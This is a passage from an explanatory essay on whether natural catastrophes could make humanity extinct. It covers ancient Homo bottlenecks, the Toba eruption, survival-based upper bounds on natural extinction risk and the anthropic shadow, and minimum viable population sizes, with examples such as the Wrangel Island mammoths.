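In July 2026, members of the original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested FitCoal against mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to construct their milder history. FitCoal predicted the tally more accurately and detected a bottleneck in simulated data that mushi missed. *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2026) reports that the team also found no significant difference between the bottlenecks in African and non-African populations. If that finding holds up, it removes the contradiction.

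The reply weakens the case against the bottleneck but doesn't answer all of it. If mushi is inaccurate, Deng and colleagues' milder history may match the real tally less closely than they thought. But showing that FitCoal can find a bottleneck in data that contain one doesn't answer the complaint that it also finds false ones.

The fossil evidence is also inconclusive. In *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum says that people left traces at a number of sites during the supposed bottleneck. There may have been no crash, or it may have affected only some populations. The people at those sites may also have no living descendants, in which case we can learn little from them about how many of our own ancestors were alive.

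The severe bottleneck looks doubtful for now, and a gentler decline is easier to believe. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage*, for example, assumed a fall from 100,000 breeding individuals to 10,000 and dated it to about 980,000 years ago. Even if the severe bottleneck happened, it would not clearly support either side of the argument about extinction, because it would mean that our ancestors came close to dying out but also that a very small population lasted for thousands of generations.

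### Why 1,280 is not a head count

Even if Hu and colleagues are right, more than 1,280 people were alive. Their figure is an effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and constant numbers, whose lines of descent, traced back in time, would meet in common ancestors at the same rate as those of the real population. The real population is usually larger because it includes children, old people and adults who never have surviving offspring.

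Unequal numbers of fathers and mothers lower the effective size further. With M fathers and F mothers it is 4MF/(M + F), so a population with 1,000 fathers and 9,000 mothers has an effective size of 3,600. Small generations also count for more than large ones, because the effective size over time is the harmonic mean of each generation's size. Nine generations of 10,000 breeding individuals and one of 100 give an effective size of about 900.

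A more serious problem is that the figure can change when the population doesn't. The anthropologist John Hawks explains that genetic programs measure how many lineages coalesce, or meet in a common ancestor, in each period and convert the result into a population size. Lineages in two separate groups can't coalesce while the groups stay apart, so a divided population looks like a large one. If the groups later merge, the estimate can fall even though the population hasn't shrunk. Parreira (2025), in *Effects of Social Structure on Effective Population Size Change Estimates*, gives a similar warning about changes in migration.

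This matters for human history because our ancestors were probably divided. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, found that living people's genomes fit much better with two ancestral populations than with one. The two split about 1.5 million years ago, merged about 290,000 years ago, and contributed roughly 79% and 21% of our ancestry. According to Hawks, the population that contributed more went through a bottleneck soon after the split, while the other was larger and more stable. A crash in one population would not have threatened all our ancestors at once.

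Some bottlenecks happen without a disaster. When a small group leaves a large population and settles elsewhere, its descendants carry only the founders' genes. This founder effect explains why the ancestors of people outside sub-Saharan Africa had a very small effective population between about 70,000 and 40,000 years ago. *Resolving out of Africa event for Papua New Guinean population* estimates an effective size of 674 for the ancestors of Papua New Guineans. The species as a whole was not reduced to a few hundred people, because many had stayed in Africa.

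Researchers have also proposed a bottleneck early in the history of *Homo sapiens*, between about 190,000 and 130,000 years ago. *The First Modern Human Dispersals across Africa* reports no clear genetic evidence for it and describes anything more than a very shallow bottleneck as unlikely.

### The Toba eruption

About 74,000 years ago, Mount Toba on the Indonesian island of Sumatra produced what was probably the largest eruption humans have witnessed. It was roughly a thousand times the size of the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines. Around the year 2000, Stanley Ambrose and Michael Rampino argued that sulphur from Toba had dimmed the sun, caused a long volcanic winter and nearly wiped out humanity.

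For years the climate record was too coarse to test this properly. Sediment from Lake Malawi in East Africa contains ash from Toba, but volcanic cooling usually lasts only a year or two, which is too short to show up in the Malawi cores. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, found a much finer record in Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. In the main dry season, cool and windy weather stirs the lake and feeds microscopic algae called diatoms, whose shells form a pale layer on the bottom. The sediment is dark for the rest of the year. A 0.3 mm thick band of glass from Toba marks the eruption, so Park and colleagues could follow the seasons after it one by one.

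A thick pale layer above the glass indicates a cool dry season in which the lake mixed unusually deeply. The thin dark layer that follows suggests poor rains. The lake returned to normal in less than two years.

Park and colleagues also estimated how much Toba cooled the region. They put later natural cooling in the same record at less than about 2°C, because greater cooling would have mixed the whole lake and spoiled the fine layers. The signal from Toba was about a quarter of the full range in the record, which implies a cooling of about 0.5°C at most, far too little to have nearly wiped out the people living there.

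Lake Chala is only one lake near the equator, so it can't show what happened everywhere. The eruption took place in the northern winter, so more of the haze would have spread north and cooled the continents there more. In parts of India, the ash was thick enough that it might have left people with fewer plants to eat. But the near-extinction theory depends on a disaster in Africa, where most of our ancestors lived, and there is no sign of one at Lake Chala.

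Genomes from southern Africa also count against the theory. The paper *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* estimated how much the effective sizes of four populations fell between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago.

| Population | Lowest effective size, as a share of its earlier peak |
|---|---|
| Khoisan (southern Africa) | 74% |
| Yoruba (West Africa) | 31% |
| European | 9% |
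| Asian | 8% |

A worldwide volcanic winter should have reduced all four populations sharply. The declines were deepest among people whose ancestors left Africa, as a founder effect would predict, although that can't explain the large fall among the Yoruba. The Khoisan figure comes from only two people's genomes, but each genome contains DNA from many ancestors. Hallett and colleagues' results also suggest that the eruption did not cause a sharp decline everywhere, since people began moving into African forests and deserts only a few thousand years later.

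### Why other human species died out

*Homo sapiens* once shared the world with several other human species, including Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo erectus*, all of which are now extinct. They made tools, and some spread across large parts of Eurasia, so human abilities and a wide range did not guarantee survival.

Other human species may have been less flexible than we are. Roberts and Stewart think they lacked the ability to be both generalist and specialist. Alex describes stone tools, 300,000 to 500,000 years old, from what is now a barren desert in Saudi Arabia. Animal remains and chemical traces in fossil teeth suggest that the toolmakers lived there when it was humid grassland, much like East Africa. *Homo erectus* also seems to have kept to familiar kinds of landscape as it spread. The comparison with our species is uncertain because older sites are scarce, and a few secure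 finds in deserts or high mountains could change it.

Neanderthals also seem to have had a small population for a long time. Hawks notes that Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes show much more inbreeding among their ancestors than African genomes do for the same period. Metcalfe (2026) reports in *What a 55,000-year-old fetus reveals about the decline of Neanderthals* that DNA from a Neanderthal fetus found in Germany shows a severe bottleneck long before the species vanished. Neanderthals survived that bottleneck and may have recovered from it, but small, inbred populations are less able to survive when conditions get worse.

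A changing climate could have wiped out the Neanderthals by shrinking the area that suited them, but this is hard to test. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* cites the small number of well-dated Neanderthal sites and, until recently, the lack of sufficiently long and detailed climate records. Many earlier models averaged the climate over long periods, which can hide the rapid changes that might have mattered most. It is also hard to separate the effects of climate from those of competition with *Homo sapiens*, who had reached southern Europe by 46,000 years ago, before Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago.

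## What humanity's survival so far says about natural risks

*Homo sapiens* has outlived the Neanderthals and all other human species. For nearly all of its history, our species lived through ice ages, eruptions and epidemics without vaccines or stores of grain. If nature often produced disasters that could kill every human, one of them would probably have done so by now. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this reasoning to estimate how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. Its method covers all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones that a sum of the known hazards would miss.

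### From years survived to yearly risk

Suppose natural causes give a species the same small chance, m, of dying out every year. Its chance of lasting at least t years is then:

P(survive t years) = e^(−mt)

A constant extinction rate is a fair approximation for many groups of fossil animals. For *Homo sapiens*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use t = 200,000 years, based on Ethiopian fossils about 195,000 years old. This is cautious, since fossils of modern-looking people from Morocco are about 315,000 years old.

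If the yearly risk of extinction (m) were 1 in 1,000, the chance of humans surviving the past 200,000 years (t) would be e^(−mt) = e^(−200), which is effectively zero. At a yearly risk of about 1 in 14,000 (m = 6.9 × 10⁻⁵), the chance is e^(−13.8), or about one in a million. At about 1 in 87,000 (m = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵), it is e^(−2.4), or about one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

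If the yearly risk of extinction is m, the risk over a century is 1 − e^(−100m), which is very nearly 100m when m is this small. A longer record of survival lowers both limits in proportion.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Probable limit per century | Near-certain limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
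| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 420 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

The annual risk of the whole genus dying out from natural causes is probably below 1 in 870,000. This figure is the most reassuring but the least relevant to a single species. Several species of *Homo* died out during the 2 million years it covers, and the genus survived because others did not.

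All of these figures are upper bounds. If the true yearly risk were 1 in 100 million, humans would have had a 99.8% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so nothing in the record suggests that the risk is anywhere near 1 in 87,000. The "one in ten" behind that limit is the chance of surviving this long if the risk is 1 in 87,000, not the probability that the risk is higher. Someone who initially thought a risk of 1 in 87,000 and a negligible risk equally plausible should now favour the negligible one by ten to one, while someone who initially favoured the higher risk by ten to one should now be undecided. The near-certain limit is much more robust, because it would take prior odds of about a million to one against it to offset the evidence.

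A short survival record sets only a loose upper limit on risk, even when there is no danger. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) estimates the yearly chance of a failure that has never happened as 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without one. A record of 200,000 years gives about 2 in a million a year. The 77 years between the first nuclear weapon and the article give about 4 in 1,000. The second figure is over 2,000 times higher only because the record is shorter. It is compatible with a large risk from nuclear weapons but is not evidence of one.

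### Whether survivors can trust their own record

If a species takes a very long time to develop science, then any species that studies its own past will find that it has survived for a long time, whether the risk of extinction was low or its ancestors were lucky. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only survivors can examine the record of their survival.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the effect makes people underestimate natural risks. They imagine a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 would have no eruption and 50 would survive one. Only one in eleven of the 550 worlds that still had people would therefore have an eruption in its past. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times as high.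 The gap widens as the event gets deadlier, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues say we should have no confidence in estimates drawn from history. They think the bias affects estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and solar flares, to the extent that these rely on traces left on Earth. Telescope surveys of asteroids largely avoid it.

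Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this could distort their own limits. They added a second uncertain event, the moment when humans become "observers" who can date fossils and analyse their own survival. They then asked how likely a 200,000-year record would be, given that humans reached that moment before dying out. They tried four models of when it comes:

- a single step with the same chance every year, such as a mutation that makes language possible;
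- a single step that becomes more likely over time, for example because the population grows;
- several steps in sequence, such as advances in tools, culture and language;
- a fixed waiting time, with no element of chance.

If observers arise through a single step that occurs at a constant rate, the bias is never large. Even if that step would take billions of years on average, the likelihood of a given risk rises only from e^(−mt) to e^(−mt) × (1 + mt). The probable limit loosens from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 51,000, and the near-certain one from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The bias stays small because, in a very dangerous world, only species that develop quickly become observers. Suppose humans typically died out after 1,000 years but needed a million years on average to develop science. The few who developed it before dying out would have done so in about 1,000 years, but our history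 is about 200 times as long.

The bias becomes serious only if it is almost impossible for observers to appear early. If science always took exactly 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 years of survival would count as evidence, and the probable limit would rise to about 1 in 4,300 a year. The models with an increasing rate or several steps can come close to this, but only with extreme settings. For a 200,000-year record to be typical at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the model with several steps needs 16. With that many steps, the chance of observers appearing is less than one in a trillion within 10,000 years and less than 0.02% within 100,000 years.

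Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such confidence unrealistic. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is only indirect evidence, because art is very different from science. Baum notes that civilisation may have needed the mild climate of the last 10,000 years, and the last 200,000 years include only one earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. Early scientists may therefore have been quite unlikely, but it is hard to justify odds as low as one in a trillion.

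Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the limits need no correction. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose them for their age. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their long lives would be good evidence for it. Neither case matches human history exactly, but Thomas concludes that our survival is also evidence.

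The mathematical part of the argument is short. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability that n periods contain k eruptions and that humans survive them all is:

(number of ways to place k eruptions in n periods) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

Once k is fixed, the chance of survival is q^k whatever the value of p. Survival therefore gives no reason to favour one value of p over another, and the best estimate of p is still k/n, as it would be for coin tosses. Ćirković and colleagues use the same expression in the general version of their own model. Their factor of 5.5 applies to the number of eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know p, but real survivors have to infer p from what they find.

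The philosophical part is more open to dispute. Thomas imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth and would have been there to record humanity's extinction if it had happened. The Martian and a human scientist could know all the same facts about past eruptions. The human also knows "I am the human", but this doesn't seem to bear on how often volcanoes erupt, so both should reach the same estimate. Thomas concedes that the conclusion depends on contested views about how to reason when the number of observers is a matter of chance. Thomas discusses this problem at length in an earlier paper, *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021).

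By this argument, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the appearance of observers for granted, when it is evidence that humans survived for a long time. Counting it as evidence restores the original limits, even with a fixed waiting time. The practical difference is small. A reader who agrees with Thomas will keep the original limits, and one who doesn't will loosen them by less than a factor of two, unless they also think early observers were nearly impossible.

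### Other species and known hazards

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared the limits with the background extinction rates of other mammals, evidence that depends much less on our own survival, if at all. The highest estimate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species a year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. This is well within the limits for *Homo sapiens*, though slightly above the limit of 1 in 870,000 for the genus. Other fossil estimates are several times lower.

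Human species seem to have had roughly similar lifespans. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate is constant, those medians imply yearly risks of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. The natural risk for a typical human species may therefore have been close to the tightest limit. It was probably somewhat lower, because our ancestors may have helped wipe out some of the other species.

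Disasters provide another check. If a hazard that kills everyone happened more often than the limits allow, the limits would have to be wrong. These are the average intervals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected:

| Event | Average interval |
|---|---|
| Eruption of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 or 1.1 million years (two estimates) |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
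| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
| Flood basalt (a vast, long-lasting outpouring of lava) | 32 million years |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |

Mass extinctions are about as rare as the worst of these. The five major ones happened less than once every 100 million years on average, and a longer list of 18 gives a rate of about one every 30 million years.

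Only eruptions come near the limits, and only on the more recent of the two estimates, which is one eruption every 17,000 years. That rate is slightly below the near-certain limit of 1 in 14,000 per year, though Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe it as higher. It is well above their other limits, but this is no contradiction as long as most such eruptions leave survivors, as even Toba did. At that rate *Homo sapiens* has lived through about twelve of them. If each had had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all twelve would have been about 7%.

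Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, looked for a limit, unbiased by selection effects, on how often planet-destroying disasters occur. One such disaster is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. By Thomas's account, they used the date when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, so they could rule out an average interval between such disasters of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence. Thomas argues that they could simply have used the age of the universe, which gives a limit of 4.5 billion years.

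### Risks that may have grown

The limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. If the risk has varied, they apply to its average, and a recent rise barely changes an average over 200,000 years. Suppose a new danger appeared 1,000 years ago and has carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year since. Humans would have had a 37% chance of being here today, so their survival is only weak evidence against such a danger. Past survival is even weaker evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the limit that they are nearly certain the risk from all natural causes falls below.

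Baum objects that natural risks may have grown too, because the harm a natural event does depends on the society it hits. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would not have harmed hunter-gatherers, but could now damage power grids and satellites. Estimates of the frequency of such storms range from once in 100 years to once in 500. According to *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, a major solar storm, a pandemic and an eruption about ten times the size of Pinatubo's each happen at least once every few hundred years on average. An eruption near Taiwan could interrupt the world's supply of computer chips. A small asteroid could explode in the air and look like a nuclear attack. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteor prompted some military reaction.

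These examples are good reasons not to use the survival record as evidence that civilisation is safe, since global civilisation is far too young. They are much weaker reasons to doubt the limits it places on extinction risk. A storm that shut down every power grid would leave the survivors without machines that humanity lacked for most of its history. Baum does describe one way in which lost technology could lead to extinction. A future population with no subsistence farmers might face a catastrophe that only subsistence farmers could survive. But there are still many such farmers today. Baum also accepts that a larger and more dispersed population may have reduced some risks, and that natural hazards nobody could survive are probably very rare.

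Baum draws on a 2018 article by David Manheim, which argues that the historical record leaves the risk of very large natural pandemics more uncertain than earlier analyses assumed. In the distant past, a pathogen that killed everyone it infected might have wiped out only one isolated group and left no recognisable archaeological trace. Suppose, for illustration, that such a pathogen emerged once every 10,000 years. Humanity would have survived about 20 of them. If air travel now carried each one to everybody, the yearly risk of extinction would be 1 in 10,000, which is higher than even the near-certain limit. Modern conditions may also make new diseases more frequent, since a larger population has more contact with wild animals, and diseases can pass to people from factory farms.

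Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that travel could turn a local danger into a global one. But by their limits, if natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern life must have multiplied the old risk at least 14-fold, or 870-fold by the strictest limit. That is a demanding claim, but the illustration above shows that it isn't absurd, because if isolation was all that protected our ancestors, losing it could multiply the risk by a very large number.

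Modern life can also reduce the risk from natural disease. Medicine and public health can slow an outbreak, and travel itself may help. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes a University of Oxford model in which frequent travel spreads milder strains of a disease, giving people who catch them partial immunity to deadlier related strains. This could not help against a pathogen with no mild relatives in circulation. Manheim's argument removes a reason for confidence about natural disease, but it doesn't show that any natural disease could kill everyone. That depends on how deadly and how contagious a disease can be at the same time, which we can't determine from how long humanity has survived.

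## How many survivors are enough, and why scattered groups help

Humanity could die out even if some people survived a pandemic or a war. A small population faces dangers that barely affect a large one, and these continue after the pandemic or war has ended. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, call this process in threatened species an "extinction vortex". Hunting or habitat loss shrinks a population, and its small size then exposes it to bad luck and inbreeding, which shrink it further.

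### How a small population dies out

Part of the danger is simple chance. In a standard model, each individual breeds or dies independently of the others, with an average of b births for every d deaths. If b is greater than d, the population tends to grow, but a run of early deaths can still finish it off. For a population that starts with n individuals, the chance that this ever happens is:

P(extinction) = (d/b)ⁿ

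If births outnumber deaths by 5%, a population of 10 has a 61% chance of dying out, a population of 50 has a 9% chance, and a population of 100 has less than a 1% chance.

The model leaves out sex, so it understates the risk to very small groups. If ten children grow up in a band of survivors, there is an 11% chance that at least eight are the same sex. Among 100 children, the chance that at least 80 are the same sex is about one in a billion.

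Inbreeding does its harm more slowly. People carry some harmful gene variants that do little damage in a single copy. Related parents often carry the same ones, so their children are more likely to inherit two copies. Bail, Hoskin and colleagues (2026), in *Seven reasons why threatened species managers must consider genetic health*, call the resulting loss of health and fertility inbreeding depression, and consider it usually unavoidable in small, isolated populations. After t generations, the average level of inbreeding, F, is:

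F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))^t

Here Nₑ is the effective population size, which is usually well below the number of people alive. After five generations, F is about 5% if Nₑ is 50 and 23% if it is 10. For comparison, F is about 6% for the child of first cousins and 25% for the child of a brother and sister.

Small groups can escape inbreeding by finding other groups, if any are within reach. Rodriguez imagined 800,000 survivors spread evenly over the world in 80,000 bands of ten. Each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to find another, while groups of 100 would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez thinks many would meet within a generation, because people would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and could light beacons or repair radios. That seems reasonable for groups on the same continent, but the calculation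 doesn't account for mountains and oceans. Rodriguez may also be too hopeful about cars, expecting petrol to last about five years when a commenter on the article estimates three to six months.

Small groups can also lose skills. Rodriguez used archery as an example in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Most learners never match their teacher, so a group needs enough learners for at least one to equal the previous generation's best archer. If each learner has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 18% with ten learners but 98% with 200. According to Rodriguez, some Polynesian islanders lost the ability to build boats, and at least one group in Tasmania apparently lost the ability to make fire. A group that lost a more essential skill than boat building, such as saving seed, might not last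 long.

### Why estimates of the minimum differ

A minimum viable population depends on how likely the population must be to survive and for how long, and biologists choose these standards differently. They also use different models. Even the simple model of births and deaths gives very different answers when its settings change a little:

| Births exceed deaths by | Minimum for a 10% risk of extinction | Minimum for a 1% risk |
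|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 95 |
| 1% | 232 | 463 |

The time horizon matters just as much. A population with a 1% risk of dying out in each generation has a 95% chance of lasting five generations, but only a 67% chance of lasting 40. If viability means a 95% chance of survival, this population is viable over five generations but not over 40.

More realistic models generally give higher minimums, because they include bad years that hit everyone at once. If a drought ruins every field in a valley, having 500 people there instead of 100 doesn't help much. Frankham and colleagues complain that most models also ignore or understate inbreeding, and that published estimates use inconsistent standards. They suggest a common standard: a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, or about 1,000 years for humans.

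Rodriguez puts the minimum number of survivors at 100 to 1,000, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A commenter traced the figure of 100 to an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, who based it on genetic evidence that groups of about seventy people had colonised Polynesia and the Americas. Another commenter pointed out that Rodriguez defines the minimum as the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity, whereas biologists normally include the risk from droughts, epidemics and other shocks. Rodriguez considers those shocks separately, so a group of 300 could be large enough by Rodriguez's definition and still have a poor chance of surviving the next decade.

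### The 50/500 rule

Conservationists have long used a rule of thumb based on genetics alone. In 1980 Ian Franklin and Michael Soulé proposed that an effective population size of 50 is enough to prevent inbreeding depression in the short term. Franklin also proposed that 500 is enough for a population to keep evolving indefinitely.

The figure of 50 came from the opinion of animal breeders and limited data on domestic and laboratory animals. Frankham and colleagues argue that it is too low for the wild, where life is harder and inbreeding does more damage. They measure a population's hidden burden in lethal equivalents. One lethal equivalent is a set of harmful variants that would cause one death on average if an individual inherited two copies of each. With L lethal equivalents per individual, the share of fitness that remains is roughly:

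Remaining fitness = e^(−LF/2)

Frankham and colleagues take L, the number of lethal equivalents, to be 12 for wild animals. Five generations at an effective size of 50 give an inbreeding coefficient (F) of about 5%, which lowers fitness, or success in surviving and reproducing, by 26%. Keeping the loss to 10% would take an effective size of 142. At an effective size of 100, the same formula gives a loss of about 14%, but they recommend at least 100, partly because natural selection may remove some of the harmful variants.

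The figure of 500 is the effective population size (Nₑ) at which mutation adds genetic variation as fast as chance removes it. Chance removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of the variation each generation, so if mutation replaces one part in 1,000, the two balance when Nₑ is 500. Frankham and colleagues object that this calculation suits traits with little effect on survival. For the traits that matter most to survival and reproduction, they estimate that a population needs an effective size of at least 1,000.

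Bail and colleagues estimate that effective size averages about a tenth of the actual population, while Frankham and colleagues use a tenth to a fifth. The revised figures of 100 and 1,000 are effective sizes, so they correspond to roughly 500 to 1,000 individuals in the short term and 5,000 to 10,000 in the long term. In *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014), Bradshaw writes that anyone who doesn't aim for populations in the thousands is "managing for extinction".

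Other biologists disagree. In a 2012 review, Jamieson and Allendorf still supported 50 and broadly accepted 500, but questioned how closely the ability to evolve is linked to extinction. Franklin also defended the original numbers, and *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000* rebutted that defence. Flather and colleagues criticised general rules in 2011, and ecologists often stress how much species differ. Frankham and colleagues reply that managers have to decide quickly, usually without good data on the species they manage, and that inbreeding harms most species in similar ways.

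The dispute matters less for human survivors than for rare animals. A threatened species' population may stay small for centuries because its habitat is small, whereas people with land and food could multiply. If a group with an effective size of 100 stayed that size, F would reach 2.5% after five generations. If it grew by 2.2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, F would reach only about 1.1%. The long-term figure of 1,000 is the effective size needed to keep adapting to change indefinitely, so a group could survive a century below it. All of this assumes that the group can grow, which depends more on food and safety than on genes.

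### Mammoths on Wrangel Island

About 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the mammoths of Wrangel Island from mainland Siberia. Marianne Dehasque and colleagues analysed 21 mammoth genomes from the species' last 50,000 years. *Last surviving woolly mammoths were inbred but not doomed to extinction* (2024) reports that the island population began with at most eight animals and grew to between 200 and 300 within 20 generations. It then lasted about 6,000 years.

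The herd was much too small by the standards of Frankham and colleagues, and its small size did harm it. Stockholm University's *New genetic study reveals the woolly mammoths' journey towards extinction* describes inbreeding depression that continued for hundreds of generations. Science News' *The last woolly mammoths offer new clues* adds that the most harmful mutations became rarer over time, probably because animals that carried them failed to breed, and that milder ones were less of a threat to the herd.

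*Excess of genomic defects in a woolly mammoth on Wrangel island* compared one late island mammoth with one from the mainland that lived when mammoths were plentiful, and suggested that genetic damage had built up in the small island population. Dehasque and colleagues later studied more genomes and found that the population had held steady until shortly before it died out about 4,000 years ago, a pattern that a slow genetic decline would be unlikely to produce. Dehasque told Advanced Science News, in *Woolly mammoths were inbred but this didn't lead to population collapse*, that a disease, a big fire or one or two bad years might have caused the extinction. However, the genomes don't cover the last 300 years, and the biologist Vincent Lynch told Science News that a genetic collapse remains possible.

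The Wrangel mammoths show that a large, slow-breeding mammal can recover from a handful of founders, but they are not typical. Rising seas stranded mammoths on other islands too, and the Wrangel herd is famous because it outlasted the rest. When it died out, there was no other population to replace it. If mammoths had been living on ten such islands, a fire or disease on one of them would probably not have ended the species.

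### The founders of the Ashkenazi population

Ashkenazi Jews are a less extreme, human example. They formed as a distinct group in the Rhineland around the tenth century and number about 10 million today. Rodriguez cites an estimate that they descend from only 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Some genetic diseases, such as Tay-Sachs, are more common among them as a result, but the population still grew rapidly. Rodriguez concludes that a population can fall below the supposed genetic minimum without dying out.

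Later work with ancient DNA makes the bottleneck look longer and less narrow. Waldman, Backenroth and colleagues (2022), in *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews*, studied 33 people from a 14th-century cemetery in Erfurt. A model that treated the ancestors of today's Ashkenazi Jews as one population fitted best with an effective size of 1,563 for 20 generations, but it didn't match the Erfurt genomes, which showed signs of a more severe bottleneck. In a better-fitting model with two groups, one had an effective size of 627 for 22 generations and contributed about half of modern Ashkenazi ancestry, while the other stayed larger until the two merged. Waldman and colleagues warn that other histories could also fit the data.

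Even an effective size of 627 for 22 generations would produce an inbreeding coefficient (F) of less than 2%, so the population's recovery is unsurprising. The case is also evidence about little besides genetics, because the founders lived among millions of other Europeans, with markets, tools and farms around them. A few hundred survivors of a global catastrophe would have none of that unless they could salvage or rebuild it.

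### Three catastrophes

In 2020, Rodriguez asked how likely a collapse of civilisation would be to cause extinction within about a generation. The analysis starts from three assumed death tolls and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

| Share killed | Survivors at first | Other damage | Population expected to remain | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Millions to hundreds of millions, if civilisation collapses | Exceedingly unlikely |
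| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, cooling, perhaps biological weapons | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

Much of the optimism rests on what Rodriguez, following the writer Lewis Dartnell, calls the grace period, the time after a collapse when people can live on leftover food, fuel, medicine and tools while they learn to farm, fish or hunt. With matches, knives, plastic bottles and survival manuals, they would not need to learn everything that stranded explorers failed to learn.

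How long the grace period lasts depends on how many people share the stored food. Suppose the world has enough to feed 8 billion people for six months. That would feed 800 million people for five years, or a little over two years if the catastrophe destroyed 55% of it, as Rodriguez assumes for a nuclear war. It would be enough to feed 800,000 people for centuries, so the food would spoil before they could eat it all. A commenter estimates that the world has only about three months of food in store just before the northern harvest. Survivors would also have to reach the food, so grain in a Kansas warehouse wouldn't help people in Chile.

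If half of all people died, Rodriguez expects that at least some regions would keep their systems running. If none did, the survivors would fight over supplies until their numbers fell to between 10 million and 100 million. One commenter rejects this forecast because half as many people would need half as much food and could shut down all but the best farms and power plants. The Black Death didn't reduce the amount of food produced per survivor. Another commenter replies that workers in essential industries might stay at home for fear of infection. This disagreement matters for the survival of civilisation but hardly affects the risk of extinction, because even 10 million people is far above any proposed minimum.

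If 99.99% of people died, humanity's survival would be much less certain. Rodriguez expects droughts, storms and disease to reduce the 800,000 survivors to tens of thousands over the following decades. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to the climate or infrastructure. Rodriguez presents the analysis as a first step, and spent only a few hours on some parts of it.

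### Why many groups are hard to wipe out

Rodriguez checks these judgements with a simple model. Suppose the survivors live in n groups, and each group has a probability q of dying out, whatever happens to the others. The chance that every group dies out is:

P(extinction) = qⁿ

The table divides 800,000 survivors into groups of different sizes.

| People in each group | Number of groups | If 90% of groups fail | If 99% of groups fail |
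|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | Effectively zero | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 80 | About 1 in 5,000 | 45% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 43% | 92% |

With 800 groups, humanity would almost certainly survive even if each group had only a 1% chance of surviving. This is the strongest form of the adaptability argument. Anyone who expects extinction has to believe either that nearly every group is doomed or that there are very few groups.

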